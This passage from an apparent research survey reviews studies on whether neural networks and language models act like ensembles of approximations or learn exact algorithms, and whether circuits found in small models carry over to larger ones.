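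"Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks" tested the view in its title on an image classifier with 110 layers in 54 blocks. Deleting almost any single block made no noticeable difference, whereas deleting any layer of a 15-layer network without skip connections reduced it to guessing. Deleting more blocks from the residual network raised its error smoothly. With ten blocks gone, only one in 1,024 of the original paths through the network remained, but it still misclassified only around 20% of images, compared with 90% for guessing among the ten classes. Error also rose gradually as more blocks were swapped.

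However, the paths are not separate members of an ensemble. The second block receives the sum y + f₁(y), and its output for a sum generally differs from the sum of its outputs for the parts. For example, if f₂ is a ReLU, y is −1 and f₁(y) is 1, the block receives 0 and returns 0. Given −1 and 1 separately, it would return 0 and 1, which add up to 1. The paths also share blocks, so their errors cannot be independent. Veit and colleagues say that residual networks are not strict ensembles.

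Iterative refinement would also explain why performance falls gradually as more blocks are skipped. If each block changes the running total only slightly, skipping one leaves the next with nearly its usual input. The experiment shows that most blocks do not depend strongly on one another, but it does not show that their errors cancel.

*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) tested the ensemble view by replacing depth with parallel branches. A 14-layer network with ten branches in each block misclassified 6.42% of images in the same ten-class task. Two 110-layer networks with the same number of weights (1.7 million) misclassified 6.61% and 6.37%. Branches in the same block cannot correct one another's outputs, so most of the deep networks' advantage did not require a long chain of corrections. Some depth still helped, since an 8-layer network with 23 branches per block misclassified 7.37%. A mostly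 parallel solution therefore exists, though the 110-layer networks may have learned a different one.

### What language models do with their depth

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) examines whether large language models build long chains of computation. Its main experiments skipped layers of Llama 3.1 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, while it processed school mathematics problems.

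Skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly changed what later layers computed. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on later layers but still changed the model's prediction. The layers in the second half therefore contribute to the prediction without building much on one another. They contribute little to predicting words beyond the next one, so the researchers concluded that they mainly refine the probabilities for the next word.

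Csordás and colleagues found no sign that the model used more layers for harder mathematics problems or for questions that required more steps of reasoning. It should have needed more layers for these if it used its depth to solve problems in stages. The researchers also fitted linear formulas that predict the activity of a deeper Qwen model from that of a shallower one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, such as those halfway through each model. The deeper model seemed to spread similar computations over more layers instead of adding new stages at the end.

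*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) compared Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, including versions trained for long reasoning, and reported that models underused their depth across sizes, training methods and tasks. It also notes that the field still needs better-validated measures of how much depth a model uses.

The weak influence of late layers on one another seems to conflict with the 70% compensation that McGrath and colleagues measured, possibly because the two studies measured different things. Csordás and colleagues measured changes in a layer's whole output, which consists of thousands of numbers. The compensation studies measured the effect on one answer's logit, which can be large even when the layer's output changes only slightly.

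Extra layers help, though with diminishing returns. Among 132 language models on a public leaderboard, deeper ones generally performed better. Averaging could explain why layers that do similar work still improve a model.

### How averaging predicts the gain from depth

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) derives how quickly the loss should fall with depth if layers average out their errors. Suppose a model has ℓ layers and each one makes a noisy estimate of the whole change the model has to make. Each layer adds 1/ℓ of its estimate, so the final error is the average of ℓ errors. If these errors are independent and have variance s², their average has variance s²/ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the error, so the part of the loss that depends on depth should be proportional to 1/ℓ, and doubling the number of layers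 should halve it.

Iterative refinement gives a different prediction if the model follows a smooth path from input to output. The layers then approximate a curve with ℓ short straight steps, each with an error proportional to 1/ℓ². If the errors are independent, their total is proportional to √ℓ · 1/ℓ² = ℓ^(−3/2), and the loss, which scales as the square of the total error, is proportional to 1/ℓ³. If the errors all point the same way, their total is proportional to ℓ · 1/ℓ² = 1/ℓ, and the loss is proportional to 1/ℓ².

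Incomplete training changes the prediction for refinement, because each layer may still compute its own step with an error proportional to 1/ℓ. When these errors are independent, they add up to an error proportional to 1/√ℓ, and the loss is again proportional to 1/ℓ.

| What the layers do | Loss due to limited depth | Effect of doubling the depth |
|---|---|---|
| Average independent estimates | 1/ℓ | Falls to a half |
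| Refine smoothly, with errors in one direction | 1/ℓ² | Falls to a quarter |
| Refine smoothly, with independent errors | 1/ℓ³ | Falls to an eighth |
| Refine smoothly, with training incomplete | 1/ℓ | Falls to a half |

Liu and colleagues tested these predictions on 203 published results from Chinchilla, a family of language models that DeepMind trained at many sizes. They fitted the loss as the sum of a constant and three terms, for width, depth and the amount of training data. The depth term was proportional to 1/ℓ^(1.2 ± 0.3). When they left out the first and last layers, which seem to do separate jobs, the exponent was 1.1 ± 0.2. Both estimates are close to the 1 that averaging predicts and well below 3. The fitted formula differed from the measured losses by 0.4% on average.

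The exponent is less certain than that small error suggests. Deeper Chinchilla models also tend to be wider, so it is harder to separate the effects of depth and width. The researchers also refitted the formula to 200 random resamples of the data and got an average exponent of 1.01 with a standard deviation of 0.02. That is hard to reconcile with the original estimate of 1.2, so the wider margin of 0.3 is safer. Comparing models with the same width and training data but different depths would be a cleaner test.

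### Does the exponent show averaging?

Even an exponent of exactly 1 would not show that the layers make independent errors. If their errors have correlation r, the earlier formula for averages gives a variance of r·s² + (1 − r)·s²/ℓ. The second term is proportional to 1/ℓ, and the first does not depend on depth, so it would be included in the fitted constant. With r = 0.1, going from 22 layers to 44 would reduce the total variance by only about 15%, but the fitted exponent would still be 1.

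The exponent is also consistent with smooth refinement in networks that are not fully trained. Liu and colleagues tested this by training small residual networks of 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer network. When all layers of the larger network had the same weights, its activity changed smoothly from layer to layer, and the exponent for the small networks was near 1 early in training and rose to about 3 later. When the larger network's layers had unrelated random weights, its activity did not change smoothly, and the exponent stayed near 1.

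The smooth case had an exception when the larger network gave almost all the probability to a few answers. Training was then much slower, and the exponent was still close to 1 when it ended. Language models also have to predict many words that are nearly certain from context. Liu and colleagues argue that smooth refinement is nevertheless an unlikely explanation, because their formula is meant to describe the effect of depth after training has converged. Their argument therefore depends on whether the Chinchilla models were close enough to convergence.

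In Pythia-410m, which has 24 layers, most middle layers turned the model's activity by a small angle of around 26°. In deeper Pythia models the angles were smaller, roughly in inverse proportion to depth. These angles fit both averaging and refinement. But successive steps along a smooth path should point in similar directions, and the changes made by neighbouring layers pointed in largely unrelated ones. The small networks that had no smooth path to follow showed the same pattern.

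Unrelated directions are mixed evidence that layers average their estimates. If all layers estimate the same change, their outputs should have something in common. Suppose two layers' changes are 80° apart and each consists of a shared part plus an independent error. The error must then be about 2.2 times as large as the shared part. Averaging 22 such layers would reduce the error to a little under half the size of the shared part. Averaging is therefore still possible, but only if individual layers are very noisy. Layers that do entirely different jobs would also make unrelated changes.

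Liu and colleagues allow for a mixture, in which groups of layers do different jobs and averaging happens within each group. They gave Pythia-12b the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", disturbed its representation of the first three words, and then restored the original activity one place at a time. An earlier group of layers stood out because it seemed to retrieve facts about the Space Needle, and a later group because it picked out Seattle. In such a model, a few extra layers would not add new steps, but removing a whole group would remove a step. Such a mixture also fits the finding that layers in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B depend on one another more than those in the second half.

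### One wide network or several thin ones

If a single wide network already gained as much from averaging as an ensemble does, splitting it into separate networks should not help. Chirkova, Lobacheva and Vetrov tested such splits in *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (2020), keeping the total number of weights the same. They trained the thinner networks from different random starts and averaged their predicted probabilities for each answer.

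One standard wide network with 36.8 million weights classified 80.60% of images correctly in a task with 100 classes. Sixteen networks, each a quarter as wide, reached 82.52% together, which is about 10% fewer errors. The researchers found the same advantage for another type of image classifier and for small translation transformers, and it persisted when they tuned the training settings for each size. A single network was better only with the smallest budgets, presumably because each part of a split network was too weak.

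Each thin network was less accurate than the wide one, so averaging more than made up for the loss. This suggests that a wide network misses some of the benefit of separate training. Its units train together and may share more of their errors, but Chirkova and colleagues did not compare errors inside the wide network with errors between the thin ones. Dern and colleagues reported that an ensemble and a single large model were nearly equal, but that result need not hold here, because training changes all the weights in these networks.

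For the same memory, however, the separate networks have more units in total than the single wide one. The number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width, so a network a quarter as wide has about a sixteenth as many weights. Sixteen of these networks together have four times as many units as the wide network, with no connections between the groups. The extra units may account for part of the advantage. A single network four times as wide as the original could hold all sixteen side by side, but it would need sixteen times as many weights. The experiment therefore shows that, above a certain size, Chirkova and colleagues got better results by dividing the weights among separate networks than by using them all to connect units within one. It doesn't show how much averaging the wide network was already doing.

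### Measuring shared errors

A more direct test would measure whether the parts of one network make the same mistakes. For the three name-mover heads in GPT-2, a researcher could use many sentences of the same form with different names and record how much each head adds to the right name's margin. The ideal contribution is about the same in every sentence, so a head's error on a sentence is its contribution there minus its average across all the sentences. The researcher could then correlate these errors between heads.

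When layers process ordinary text, their ideal contribution is unknown and differs from word to word. The average prediction of many separately trained copies of the model could serve as a substitute. Training the copies would take a lot of compute for a large model but would be practical for a small one.

Parts form a true ensemble only if each favours the right answer on the same inputs and their errors have a correlation well below 1. By the earlier formula for the effective number of members, the 22 middle layers of Pythia-410m would be equivalent to about seven independent layers if their errors had a correlation of 0.1, and to fewer than two at 0.5.

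A low correlation does not by itself show that a model is a simple ensemble. Two heads that work on different kinds of text will have nearly unrelated outputs, so the researcher should include only inputs on which both are active. Refinement can also produce low or even negative correlations, because later layers correct earlier errors. To detect refinement, the researcher could add a small random disturbance to one layer's output and measure how the later layers respond. They would partly cancel the disturbance if the model refines its guess, but would continue as before in a simple ensemble. The researcher would have to hold the normalisation factor fixed, since rescaling could otherwise look like a correction.

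## Tasks on which larger models approach one exact rule

Transformers that infer a linear relation from examples in their input provide the strongest evidence against a general trend towards ensembles. On this task, small networks behave like crude textbook methods, while larger ones come close to the best possible method.

### Learning a relation from examples

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of 40 input-output pairs. Each input x is a list of eight numbers, and the output y is the sum of those numbers after each is multiplied by a hidden coefficient. The coefficients differ from sequence to sequence, so the network has to work them out from the pairs it has seen so far to predict the next output. Researchers call this kind of learning, in which the network's weights stay fixed, in-context learning.

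There are three standard ways to estimate the coefficients:

- **Gradient descent** starts from a guess, here zero, and repeatedly changes it in the direction that reduces the squared errors fastest.
- **Least squares** picks the coefficients with the smallest sum of squared errors. If several sets fit equally well, the version used here takes the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients.
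- **Ridge regression** adds a penalty, λ times the sum of squared coefficients, to the squared errors. It therefore prefers small coefficients even if they fit slightly worse.

Suppose there is only one coefficient, and the examples are x = 1, y = 2 and x = 2, y = 4. Least squares gives (1·2 + 2·4)/(1² + 2²) = 10/5 = 2. Ridge regression with λ = 1 gives 10/(5 + 1), or about 1.67. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.05 gives 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and gets closer to 2 with every step.

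The best method depends on the data. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, least squares recovers the coefficients if the data has no noise and includes enough suitable examples. If the outputs are noisy, and the noise and coefficients both follow bell curves, ridge regression gives the best estimate on average. The best λ is then the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the coefficients. Without noise, λ is zero and ridge regression becomes least squares.

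Akyürek and colleagues compared the networks' predictions with those of each method on data without noise. They used sequences with fewer examples than coefficients, where the methods disagree most.

| Layers | Closest method |
|---|---|
| 1 | One step of gradient descent, though the match was poor |
| 2 to 4 | Ridge regression |
| 8 or more | Least squares |

Width had a similar effect. With eight coefficients, a network needed a width of at least 16, meaning 16 numbers for each position in the sequence, to come close to ridge regression. With 16 coefficients, it needed at least 32. The best network had 16 layers and a width of 512, and its average squared difference from least squares was below 0.01. At every noise level, the researchers found that the network matched ridge regression more closely with the theoretically best λ than with any other λ they tested.

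Large networks therefore approach the optimal estimator in this setting. No method can determine eight coefficients from five examples, so the exact rule here is the one that computes the best possible estimate.

### A change of method or more steps of the same one

A single iterative method could produce the pattern in the table, where networks seem to switch between three algorithms as they get deeper. In the example with one coefficient, gradient descent passes ridge regression's answer of 1.67 between its second and third steps and then approaches the least-squares answer. Deeper networks have room for more steps, so as depth increases they could resemble one gradient step, then ridge regression and finally least squares, all while using the same method. With eight coefficients the resemblance is looser, because gradient descent learns some combinations of coefficients faster than others.

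Akyürek and colleagues also probed the networks, using a version of the task with four coefficients. The probes could recover the sums of inputs times outputs (the 10 in the example above) from around layer 7, and the least-squares coefficients from around layer 12. This order is consistent with the network computing the estimate in stages. But neither the probe results nor the close predictions rule out an ensemble that adds up many imperfect estimates.

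Depth helps more on some versions of the task than on others. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) analyses a simplified transformer without the usual nonlinear functions. If the inputs follow the same statistical pattern in every sequence, extra depth helps only when the sequence contains few examples. If the pattern changes between sequences, depth helps however many examples there are. This may be because a network can store the correction for a fixed pattern in its weights and apply it in one step, but has to compute the correction for a changing pattern from the examples, which takes more steps.

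Even large transformers do not solve least-squares problems as precisely as a standard numerical program. Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, gave transformers problems with five coefficients and 20 noise-free examples, enough to determine the answer exactly. At first, adding layers improved accuracy faster than adding steps to gradient descent did, but the gains then levelled off, with little difference between 32 and 64 layers. The average squared error remained around 10⁻⁸, about a million times the limit set by the computer's arithmetic.

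The networks also failed on larger numbers. If all outputs are multiplied by ten, a least-squares program gives coefficients ten times as large, and its squared error grows by a factor of about 100. The same change increased a 12-layer transformer's squared error by a factor of about 10⁸. The network had therefore learned a close approximation for the range of numbers it was trained on, rather than the general procedure.

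Multiplication seems to be one obstacle to high precision. Two-layer transformers learned to copy numbers and compute weighted sums with errors below 10⁻⁸, but an eight-layer transformer only reduced its error to about 10⁻⁶ when multiplying pairs of numbers. Liu, Grogan and colleagues proved that a single layer of ordinary attention cannot square every number exactly. They then built networks from operations that can multiply exactly and trained them to perform one step of gradient descent. Repeating that step reduced the error to about 10⁻¹³. On this task, changing the architecture and the training improved precision far more than adding layers did.

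### Recalling known tasks or applying a general rule

Akyürek and colleagues drew new coefficients for every training sequence, so their networks could not memorise them. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues instead chose a fixed number of coefficient sets, which they called tasks, and used only those in training. A network can then do well either by applying ridge regression, which works for any coefficients, or by memorising the tasks and identifying which one fits the examples.

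The recall method averages the known tasks, giving more weight to those that fit the examples better. Each task's weight is proportional to e^(−S/(2σ²)), where S is its sum of squared errors on the examples and σ² is the variance of the noise. In these experiments σ² was 0.25, so a task with S = 1 gets e² (about 7.4) times the weight of a task with S = 2. No method has a lower expected error on the training tasks, but the recall method does badly on other tasks.

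Transformers trained on few tasks behaved like the recall method, while those trained on many behaved like ridge regression. To find the boundary, Raventós and colleagues trained networks on more sequences without adding new tasks. The extra data moved the network towards recall if the number of tasks was below a threshold. Above that threshold, it moved the network towards ridge regression, even though recall would have had a lower training loss.

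The boundary depended on the size of the network: it was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks for a network with four layers and a width of 64, and between 16,384 and 32,768 for one with eight layers and a width of 128. With 8,192 tasks, more data should therefore push the small network towards the general rule and the large one towards recall. Making the small network wider or deeper raised its boundary, but making the large network wider had no effect. Stronger weight decay lowered the boundary but also made predictions less accurate.

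Akyürek and colleagues found that larger networks came closer to the general rule when new tasks never ran out. The results above restrict how far that finding applies, because extra capacity can make a network more likely to store the tasks when their number is limited.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the choice between the general rule and recall as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity, as singular learning theory also does. They measure a method's complexity by the compressed size of its program together with the data it needs. The recall method must store every task, so its compressed size grows as tasks are added, while the general rule's stays the same. The general rule therefore has the advantage early in training, and the recall method can overtake it later. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context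 Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) found the same switch from ridge regression to recall and explained it by estimating the learning coefficients of the two solutions.

Wurgaft and colleagues model a network's prediction as a weighted average of the two methods' predictions. One of their tasks is to predict the colour of the next ball drawn from an urn. Suppose the balls are red or blue, and the network was trained on two urns, one with 90% red balls and the other with 20%. After two red balls and a blue one, the recall method gives the first urn a weight of 72% and puts the probability of red at 70%. The general rule, which allows for urns of any composition, puts it at (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 60%. A network that weighted the two methods equally would put it at 65%.

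With only three adjustable numbers for each kind of task, the theory accounted for an average of 97% of the variation in the transformers' regression predictions. This is strong evidence about how the transformers behave, but weaker evidence about how they work internally, because the researchers did not look for two separate circuits inside them.

Networks with wider MLP layers relied more on recall. The theory fits this result when the penalty for complexity is smaller in wider networks. But that penalty was inferred from the networks' predictions, so it describes the effect of width without explaining it.

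Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute whether the general rule is permanent above the boundary that Raventós and colleagues found. In the urn task, networks kept moving slowly towards recall even with many training urns. The theory predicts that the time until the switch to recall grows faster than the number of tasks, so with many tasks the switch might come too late for an experiment to detect. The two studies made this comparison on different tasks, which may also explain the disagreement. Beyond regression and urns, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports recall with few tasks and a general rule with many, for sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before it.

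### Exact shortcuts for step-by-step tasks

Some tasks seem to require as many steps as there are inputs. Suppose a light is off and a network reads the instructions 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 1, where 1 means "flip the switch" and 0 means "leave it". If the network follows them one at a time, the light is on after the first instruction, then on, off, on, on, off, off and on.

A network can reach the same answer without following each step. The light is on if the number of flips is odd, and here there are five. An attention layer can weight all eight inputs equally and compute their average, 5/8. The next layer then only has to classify a count of five as odd. A number's parity is whether it is odd or even.

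Another way is to combine neighbouring instructions in pairs. The pairs 1 0, 1 1, 0 1 and 0 1 amount to flip, leave, flip and flip. Combining these in pairs gives flip and leave, which together amount to one flip. Each round halves the number of instructions, so eight instructions take three rounds and 100 take seven.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied shortcuts for simulating automata, which are machines with a finite number of states and a fixed rule for how each input changes the state. They define a shortcut as a solution whose depth grows more slowly than the length of the input. They proved that transformers can represent an exact shortcut for every automaton, with depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length. For many automata, the depth does not have to grow at all.

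A shallow network can therefore implement an exact algorithm even if it cannot carry out every step in turn. The construction would be impractical for Othello-GPT, however, because the width it requires grows with the number of states, and Othello has a vast number of possible positions.

The researchers trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs. For each automaton, the best of 20 networks reached more than 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. The networks had not memorised the answers, because they had seen at most a million sequences, and even an automaton with only two possible inputs has 2¹⁰⁰ sequences of that length. More complex automata needed deeper networks.

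The networks failed on inputs that differed from their training data. For the light switch, each training input had a 50% chance of being a 1, so more than 99% of 100-input sequences had between 35 and 65 of them. If the chance is 80%, the count is usually around 80, which almost never occurs in training. Accuracy fell as the share of 1s moved away from 50%, and it was lower for rare counts. The networks also failed on longer sequences. Both results fit a network that counts the 1s but has learned which counts are odd only for those common in training.

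A counting shortcut can be exact for every sequence up to a certain length and still fail on longer ones, so whether it is an exact or an approximate algorithm depends on which inputs the task includes. It fails at the step that decides whether the count is odd or even. A network with units that compute cosines could use cos(πn) for this step, which is 1 for every even count n and −1 for every odd one, so it would not have to learn each count separately.

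Recurrent networks, which update a stored state after each input, made no errors in these tests. Transformers did equally well when Liu, Ash and colleagues trained them to output the state after each step and to attend mainly to recent positions.

### Tracking states in larger models

Do larger models replace such shortcuts with a rule that works at any length? In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to work out the order of a few objects after a series of rearrangements. The models differed in size, architecture and earlier training, but each learned one of two methods.

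One method combines neighbouring rearrangements, as in the example with the light switch. The other first uses parity to rule out half of the possible orders. Five objects have 120 possible orders, and an odd number of swaps can produce only 60 of them. The model then combines rearrangements to find the correct order among those 60. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly combines a rough sum with the last digit, but here the first stage only halves the options, which leaves most of the narrowing to the second.

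The method a model learned varied between training runs, and training on a different task first could also influence which one it learned. The method that starts with parity sometimes did much worse on long sequences, because its second stage was hard to learn reliably. Li, Guo and Andreas found no sign that any of the models followed the rearrangements one at a time.

A transformer's depth limits how many updates it can carry out one after another. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) explains that each new state has to pass to a later layer, unless several updates combine into one simpler step, such as counting flips. The model can also avoid the limit by writing out intermediate results and reading them back in at its first layer.

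A shortcut that works at one length may not work at another. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) reports that transformers learn state tracking fairly efficiently when all sequences have the same length, but need much more data to learn it at several lengths, even when the training data includes all of those lengths. A network that had learned the rule for a single state update could reuse it at every length.

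*What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) compares larger fixed-depth transformers with models that apply the same layers repeatedly. Giving the repeating models more capacity helped them handle longer sequences if the inputs had a suitable form. Larger fixed-depth transformers improved much less. But the repeating models' accuracy also fell to nearly chance on much longer sequences, so they had not learned a rule that works at every length either.

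Adding a recurrent part to a transformer does not guarantee that the model will use it. *Delayed Attention Training Improves Length Generalization in Transformer–RNN Hybrids* (2025) found that models with both recurrence and attention still learned shortcuts that failed on longer inputs. Delaying attention training prevented this. The models could represent the step-by-step solution under either training schedule, so the schedule determined whether they learned it.

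### An exact rule that competes with a heuristic

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained transformers to decide which points in a network of links are connected, directly or through other points. They observed an exact algorithm and a rough rule competing within the same weights. The exact algorithm follows links outwards. In a simplified transformer, each layer can combine three stretches of a path, so L layers can handle distances of up to 3ᴸ links, such as 9 links with two layers and 27 with three. The rough rule ignores the paths and predicts that two points are connected if both have many links.

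Standard two-layer transformers were almost perfect on new random graphs with 20 points. They failed on nearly every graph made of two separate chains of ten points, although no two points in the same chain are more than nine links apart. The rough rule also fails on two separate groups in which every point links to all the others in its group, because all the points have many links but no path joins the groups.

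Ye and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the weights of the simplified transformer split into a part for the exact algorithm and a part for the rough rule. Training on graphs with unconnected points weakens the rough rule, because it often predicts connections that do not exist. Training on graphs with connected points too far apart for the exact algorithm strengthens the rough rule, because only that rule can get those pairs right.

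The researchers therefore removed graphs with distances beyond the network's limit from the training data. In a one-layer simplified transformer, the share of the weights that served the exact algorithm then rose to nearly 100%. Standard two-layer transformers trained on the restricted data also succeeded on the separate chains. Leaving a few graphs beyond the limit in the training data did no harm.

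Adding layers to the standard transformers did not solve the problem. This is surprising because three layers should cover 27 links, and points in a 20-point graph are at most 19 links apart, so every training graph should be within the network's limit. One-layer networks can handle up to three links, but in another experiment they did not learn to handle three when trained only on distances of up to two. Deeper networks may likewise need training graphs that use their full depth, which could explain why adding layers did not help.

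### When an exact rule should win

These studies suggest conditions that should favour an exact rule, though researchers have not yet tested most of them separately. One condition is that the available approximations make the same mistakes. For example, a hundred units that count links all give the same wrong answer about two separate groups, so combining their answers does not help. In modular addition, by contrast, the circles can correct one another because each is weak on different inputs.

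A researcher could test this by training networks on a task with an exact rule and 11 simple clues, each of which is right 80% of the time. A majority vote of the clues is right 98.8% of the time if they fail independently, but only 80% of the time if they all fail together. Networks should learn the exact rule more often when the clues fail together, as long as the rule is equally hard to learn in both cases.

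A strict accuracy requirement should also favour an exact rule. If estimates have independent errors, reducing the squared error of their average by a factor of a million takes a million times as many estimates. In the regression example with one coefficient, each step of gradient descent halves the error, so ten steps reduce the squared error by about as much. This may explain part of the difference between regression and modular addition. A regression network benefits from every gain in precision, while a network that picks the highest logit can tolerate noise once its margin is large enough. A researcher could test this explanation by training the same regression networks to give either precise values or only the nearest whole number, and comparing how their methods change with size. The exact rule loses its advantage if the network cannot carry out the steps precisely, as the experiments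 with multiplication show. The errors of well-arranged approximations can also cancel much faster than independent errors, as they do with the evenly spaced phases in modular addition.

Inputs beyond the training range can be used to test whether a network's rule is general, but they cannot affect what it learns. The training data has to make narrow solutions perform poorly, for example by including many tasks, lengths or counts. For the light switch, a researcher could vary the share of 1s in training and then test the networks on longer sequences. If they still failed, the more varied training data would have extended their shortcut without replacing it with a general rule. Training data can also be too hard, as it was when the graphs exceeded a network's depth limit.

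A network deep enough to implement an exact rule may still not learn it. In modular addition, extra layers reduced the number of frequencies, but not to one. A researcher could use the connectivity task to separate the effect of depth from the effect of matching depth to the data, by training networks with one to four layers on the same graphs, with distances of up to nine links, and testing them on separate chains of ten points. If depth itself favours the exact algorithm, accuracy should keep rising beyond two layers. If the match matters more, accuracy should peak at two layers, where the longest distances in the data equal the network's limit.

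## Predicting a larger model's mechanism from a smaller one

Reverse-engineering a neural network takes more work as the network grows, so researchers mostly do it on small models. Their results help explain a larger model only if it shares something with the small one, which could be the abstract algorithm, the kinds of components that carry it out, the number of components, or the exact circuit.

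In GPT-2 small's circuit for the sentences about Mary and John, for example, the abstract algorithm is to rule out the repeated name and copy the other one. Name movers are one kind of component, and the exact circuit specifies which attention heads take part and how they connect.

### Circuits across the Pythia models

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. These models share a design and were trained on the same text, and copies of each are available from 154 points in training. The researchers used four tasks: the sentences about two names, choosing between "he" and "she", making a verb agree with its subject, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit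 that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

The abstract algorithm for the sentences about names carried over well. For each step, the researchers divided the effect of removing the expected heads by the effect of removing everything that could influence that step. The result was generally above 50% in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion weights, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. (The 70-million model could not do the task.)

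The kinds of component also mostly carried over. The larger models used heads that directly detect a repeated name, but the 160-million-parameter model did not. Copy suppression heads, which lower the scores of words that have already appeared, helped the Pythia models by lowering the wrong name's score, whereas in GPT-2 small they lowered the right name's score.

The circuit's exact components changed even within one model during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training text and stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over its role, but the algorithm stayed the same.

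Larger models tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between a model's size and its average number of circuit components was 0.9 for the task with years, 0.72 for names and for verbs, and 0.6 for pronouns. But Pythia has only six models in this range, so a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only the correlation for years does.

Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can solve, and they warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

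### A task that only the large model could do

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied how the version of Chinchilla with 70 billion weights answers multiple-choice questions by giving the letter A, B, C or D. It chose the right letter 68% of the time, while versions with one billion and seven billion weights scored 25% and 26%, about the same as guessing. The smaller models also failed when they only had to find the option that contained a given word, so a lack of knowledge was not the only problem. The researchers suspect that multiple-choice questions are rare in the training text, rather than hard to learn.

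None of the smaller Chinchilla models in the study had a working circuit that could be used to predict the large model's circuit. The methods for finding circuits still worked on the large model. Of its 5,200 attention heads and MLP layers, 45 accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect on the correct letter. When the researchers copied the activity of these 45 from one question into another, they carried over most of the model's performance on the first question.

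Some of the 45 were "correct letter" heads, which attend to the label of the right answer and copy it, much as name movers copy a name. Others attended mainly to one fixed letter, whichever answer was right. Most of these heads cannot solve the task alone, although Lieberum and colleagues note that they might together. Most of the MLP layers also helped strongly with only one or two letters. The large model therefore used a familiar kind of component, but alongside many that handled only part of the task.

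### Replications and failures

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) examines induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. In Qwen2.5 models, these heads depended on other heads that recognise which context the text is in. The researchers repeated part of the study on four models from other families or generations, with 0.6 to 3 billion weights, and found the same kinds of head with similar roles.

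*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) compared directions in a model's activity instead of attention heads. In six models with 124 million to 32 billion weights, a single direction controlled whether the model chose a singular or a plural verb, and reversing the activity along that direction reversed the choice. The similarity is striking, but a model choosing between two outcomes has to reduce its evidence to a single number at some point. Many different components could contribute to that number.

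Circuits can also differ between models of the same size. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports different circuits for the same tasks in Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE models with about a billion weights. If the largest models also differ in this way, researchers will have to analyse each one separately. The study suggests that models of one type may still share parts of their circuits. For example, mixture-of-experts models like OLMoE, which use only some of their weights for each word, may all build these circuits on heads that attend to the previous word.

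The number of components is harder to predict than their kinds. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) removed attention heads one by one, always choosing the one whose removal did the most damage, until a model had lost 80% of its performance.

| Model | Heads in the model | Names | Induction | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 5 | could not do it | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 2 | 22 | 50 |
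| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Venkatesh attributes the difference between the families to Qwen2.5's design, in which groups of heads share the same keys and values, the numbers that determine what a head can attend to and what it copies. This makes the comparison uneven, because removing one shared set in Qwen2.5-7B disables seven heads at once. The two families were also trained on different data. Within Pythia, the number of heads used for induction rose with model size, but their share of all heads fell from 5.7% to 2.7%.

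### Predicting a circuit directly

In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tried to predict a larger model's circuit from a smaller one's. They scored the importance of each attention head and MLP layer in the small model, and trained a table of weights that converts these scores into scores for the larger model. To test the prediction, they kept only the larger model's highest-ranked components, measured how much of its behaviour remained, and averaged the result over circuits of different sizes.

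The table below gives their results for multiple-choice questions. The last column shows how much the prediction improved on a random ranking, as a fraction of the improvement from a directly found circuit.

| Models | Random | Predicted | Found directly | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 105% |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 34% |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 27% |
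| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 14% |

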